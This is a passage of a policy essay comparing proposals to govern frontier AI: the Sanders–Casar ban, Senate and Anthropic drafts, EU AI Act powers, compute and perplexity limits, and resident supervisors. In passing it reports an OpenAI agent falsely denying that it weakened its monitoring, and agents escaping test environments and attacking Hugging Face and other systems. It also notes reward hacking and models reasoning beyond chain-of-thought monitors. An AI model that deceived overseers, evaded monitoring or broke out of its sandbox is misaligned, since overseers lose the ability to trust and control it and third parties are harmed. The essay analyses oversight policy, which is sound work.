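The first definition is broader than its name suggests because a system only has to match people. OpenAI's agents already finish many short research tasks without help, and other models have solved mathematical problems that people could not. A strict official could argue that these systems already qualify, although a lenient one could point to the tasks they still fail.

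Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Anthropic already filters its models' conversations for help with such weapons, and one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied having weakened its monitoring. Read literally, the list might cover models that people use every day, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

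The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had opened and written its rules. Developers would then submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing the system to the public. The early check matters because OpenAI's agents did their damage at Hugging Face during testing, before a rule about public release would have applied.

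Writing the rules could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the new department took as long, the pause would last two and a half years, five times the six months that Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need to catch up. Sanders and Casar would have the United States seek a worldwide ban and use export controls in the meantime. Some opponents in the industry, however, want an international agreement before any compulsory American pause.

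The department would monitor the most capable systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Inspectors would need access to the data centres and the models running in them, because published reports wouldn't be enough.

A board of experts would advise the cabinet-level department, but the department would make the decision, and its head would answer to the president. A president who wanted to win a race could therefore appoint someone who approved nearly everything. A company the department refused could probably sue, since American courts can normally review a federal agency's final decisions.

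Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that violators would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Penalties this severe would deter deliberate violations, but they are poorly suited to a loosely defined ban. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a researcher could start a lawful project and find that it had produced a forbidden system.

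Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised its sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one.

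### Narrower American bills

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced an older and narrower bill, S. 2938. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with the programme's requirements. According to the text on congress.wiki, these include handing over detailed information about how the developer trained and designed the system. The prohibition therefore serves mainly to obtain evidence, and a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model even after a bad test result.

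The fine would be at least $1 million a day. That minimum is less than 2% of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, so such a company might decide to pay. Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed the bill's September 2025 referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action, and that was still the case in June 2026. This bill too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

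Senate negotiators have been working on a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft as of mid-September, when the text was still unpublished. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

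John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. They had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. The draft would override state AI laws, so a weak federal veto could leave people with less protection than some states already provide.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web reported that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It also reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's provision on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

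Suppose experts disagree about a model and a court needs three months to decide. Under the Senate draft, the government could block the model before the court ruled, and it might stay unreleased during the company's challenge. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could be on sale for those three months unless the court ordered a temporary halt. The word "imminent" makes the government's task harder still, because nobody has been harmed before a release and the danger may depend on who obtains the model.

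Dario Amodei has since published broader principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators could supply the evidence a court would ask for, if the law let them give it to the government.

### Powers the European Commission already has

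Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose models, test the models, and restrict their access to the European market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangers. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

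The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The provider can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has not yet fully used these powers against a leading developer, but Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could block the sale of a finished model but might have no power over it during testing, even if it attacked a European company.

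The schemes also differ in what happens to a new model if officials do nothing.

| Scheme | Who can stop a release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10538 | Department of Artificial Intelligence | The model stays unreleased |
| S. 2938 | Department of Energy, if the developer doesn't comply | A developer that complies can release |
| Senate draft | Federal government | The release goes ahead |
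| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | The release goes ahead |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The release goes ahead |

An understaffed department would therefore inconvenience developers under H.R. 10538 but help them under the Senate draft. Even without repealing anything, Congress could weaken most of these vetoes by giving officials too little money to test models.

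### Limits on computing power

Officials would have less to argue about if a numerical threshold triggered restrictions. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on how much computation developers may use to train an AI system and how much anyone may use to run it. Governments would first need standard ways to measure and report both.

A cap on training limits how capable a model can become, while a cap on operation limits how fast it works and how many copies can work together. If a cap allowed only 1,000 agents to work on a problem instead of 10,000, the same work would take about ten times as long, and people would have more time to notice that something was wrong.

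Aguirre would enforce the caps through the law and through security features built into AI chips, like those that keep a stolen phone locked. These features might block a forbidden job before any inspector or court became involved. Governments could check compliance by tracking the supply chain, because only a few companies make the chips.

He targets systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and would make their developers strictly liable for harm. Systems with only one or two of these qualities could remain useful tools under lighter rules, so his proposal is less of a blanket ban than a cap alone. But computation is only a rough measure of the three qualities, and a fixed cap on training computation would weaken as methods improved, just as a cap set by treaty would.

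### Perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would limit a result of training instead of the computation used. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict text. He therefore wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text.

Suppose a model reads a text one token at a time and gives the four tokens that actually come next probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Multiplied together, these make 1%. Perplexity is one divided by that product, with a root taken to match the number of tokens:

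(1/0.01)^(1/4) = 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.16

On average, the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same four tokens probabilities of 50%, 50%, 80% and 20%, which would raise the product to 4% and lower the perplexity to about 2.24. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which here falls from 1.15 to 0.80.

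OpenAI tests its models on a collection of its own source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The scores in the second column below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns follow from them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
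|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2 | about 50% |

These differences look small but add up over a long text. For a 100-token passage, the third model would give the actual text a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 would.

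Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they better understand their models' behaviour. They would also first need better monitoring methods, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that companies would agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

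Eight days later, OpenAI and its leaders adopted the idea in their essay on keeping people in control. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Constantin notes that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over Aguirre's cap on training computation. If someone finds a method that halves the computation a model needs, the cap allows a stronger model, but the perplexity limit is unaffected. A perplexity limit might also protect monitoring. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, which is consistent with what OpenAI's researchers found. Perplexity could then be an early sign that chain-of-thought monitors are about to become less useful,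 even if it is a poor guide to everything else.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

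Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while its o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.88 would therefore have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

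OpenAI's record supports him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were released almost three years apart. If a limit just below GPT-4's score had been set in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress it made before 2026.

His second objection is that developers can change the number through their training choices or the format of the test, without changing how capable the model is. For example, a company could lower the average loss per token by dividing the same text into shorter tokens. If the total loss stays at 900, going from 1,000 tokens to 1,125 lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.80. Dividing by the number of characters instead would close this loophole, but others would remain.

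He also warns that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger because it can, for example, teach the model reward hacking. A company that reached the limit could keep improving its products only by doing more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue despite the limit. Among open-weight models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as frontier capability, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If leading models had been gaining ten points a year on a capability index, a limit would slow them to about five. Companies would probably move money and researchers into the methods still allowed, so he thinks a limit would at most halve the rate of progress. He doesn't know whether the estimate applies to the leading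 companies' private models.

Halving the speed would still help a lot if people used the extra time to improve monitoring. Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". Anthropic would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The companies disagree more about how much to rely on a single measure than about whether to measure.

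### What OpenAI's proposal leaves open

OpenAI has not chosen the first limit. Companies have little basis for choosing one, because nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one predicted where on the scale each capability would fall. Pachocki expects something important to happen between 0.68 and 0.70. Lower scores mean stronger models, so a cautious limit would have to be above that range. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, concluded from OpenAI's two principles that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That goes too far, but no company has to change its plans until someone names a number.

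OpenAI has also not said who would check the scores. Other companies can't repeat its measurement without its private source code, and if OpenAI shared the code, they could lower their scores by training on it. According to oaoage, Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so people can compare how fast the two companies' scores fall but not the scores themselves. An outside tester could solve this by running every company's model on a secret collection of new text.

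The tester would need to see models at an early stage, when companies guard them closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far a company's secrecy can limit an outsider's report. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help its competitors. That is a fair reason to withhold details from the public, but it would not justify withholding them from an official with a duty of secrecy.

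OpenAI named no punishment for a company that crosses a limit. Competitors could punish the company, for example by jointly refusing to sell it computing power, but that might break competition law. A government could punish the company more easily. If the Senate bill passed, officials could treat crossing an agreed limit as a reason to block the company's model.

### Supervisors inside the companies

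A permit or a limit takes effect at particular moments, but a company can become less safe between those moments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this by stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The inspectors have offices on site and can walk through the plant, read its records and question its staff on any day of the year.

Banking supervision is probably a closer model for AI, because most of the evidence is in documents and computer systems. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Big banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supervisors also attend internal meetings and demand further documents when something puzzles them. They mostly check whether the bank manages its own risks properly, and investigate a particular risk themselves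 only when they have a reason to.

An AI company's agents can take millions of actions, too many for a team of this kind to read. The team could instead check that the company's monitors were on, plant known bad actions to see how many the monitors caught, and repeat a safety test that had a surprising result. It could also find out which employees were worried and ask them why. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests figures the team might track, including how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

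The work would cost little by the industry's standards. Suppose six American companies each had a team of 20 supervisors, and each supervisor cost $1 million a year because the government would be competing with the companies for experts. The teams would cost $120 million a year. If each team also ran ten investigations a year as expensive as METR's analysis of the attack on Hugging Face, the computing would add $24 million. Aguirre puts annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the total of $144 million would be less than 0.1% of it. The companies could pay through fees, as nuclear operators and large banks do.

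The companies would also have to pay for the time their engineers spend answering questions and collecting records. But continuous supervision might shorten the wait for permits, because a resident team would have followed the model since its training began. A department that first sees a model when the developer applies for approval has to learn everything about it while the developer waits.

The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed would see much of what a bank supervisor can see but would have no legal authority to make the company act.

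Even supervisors with that authority may be slow to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. A supervisor of AI companies could also hesitate to act against a model worth billions of dollars, especially if its evidence was a worrying pattern rather than a proven danger.

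Close contact also makes capture more likely, meaning that supervisors come to serve the company instead of the public. Some may hope for a job there at several times their salary, while others start to see things as the company's staff do. A government can require a waiting period before supervisors join the company, and move them to a different company every few years. With each move, the government would lose some of the detailed knowledge that made the supervisor useful, and with only about six companies to supervise, there would be few places to send people.
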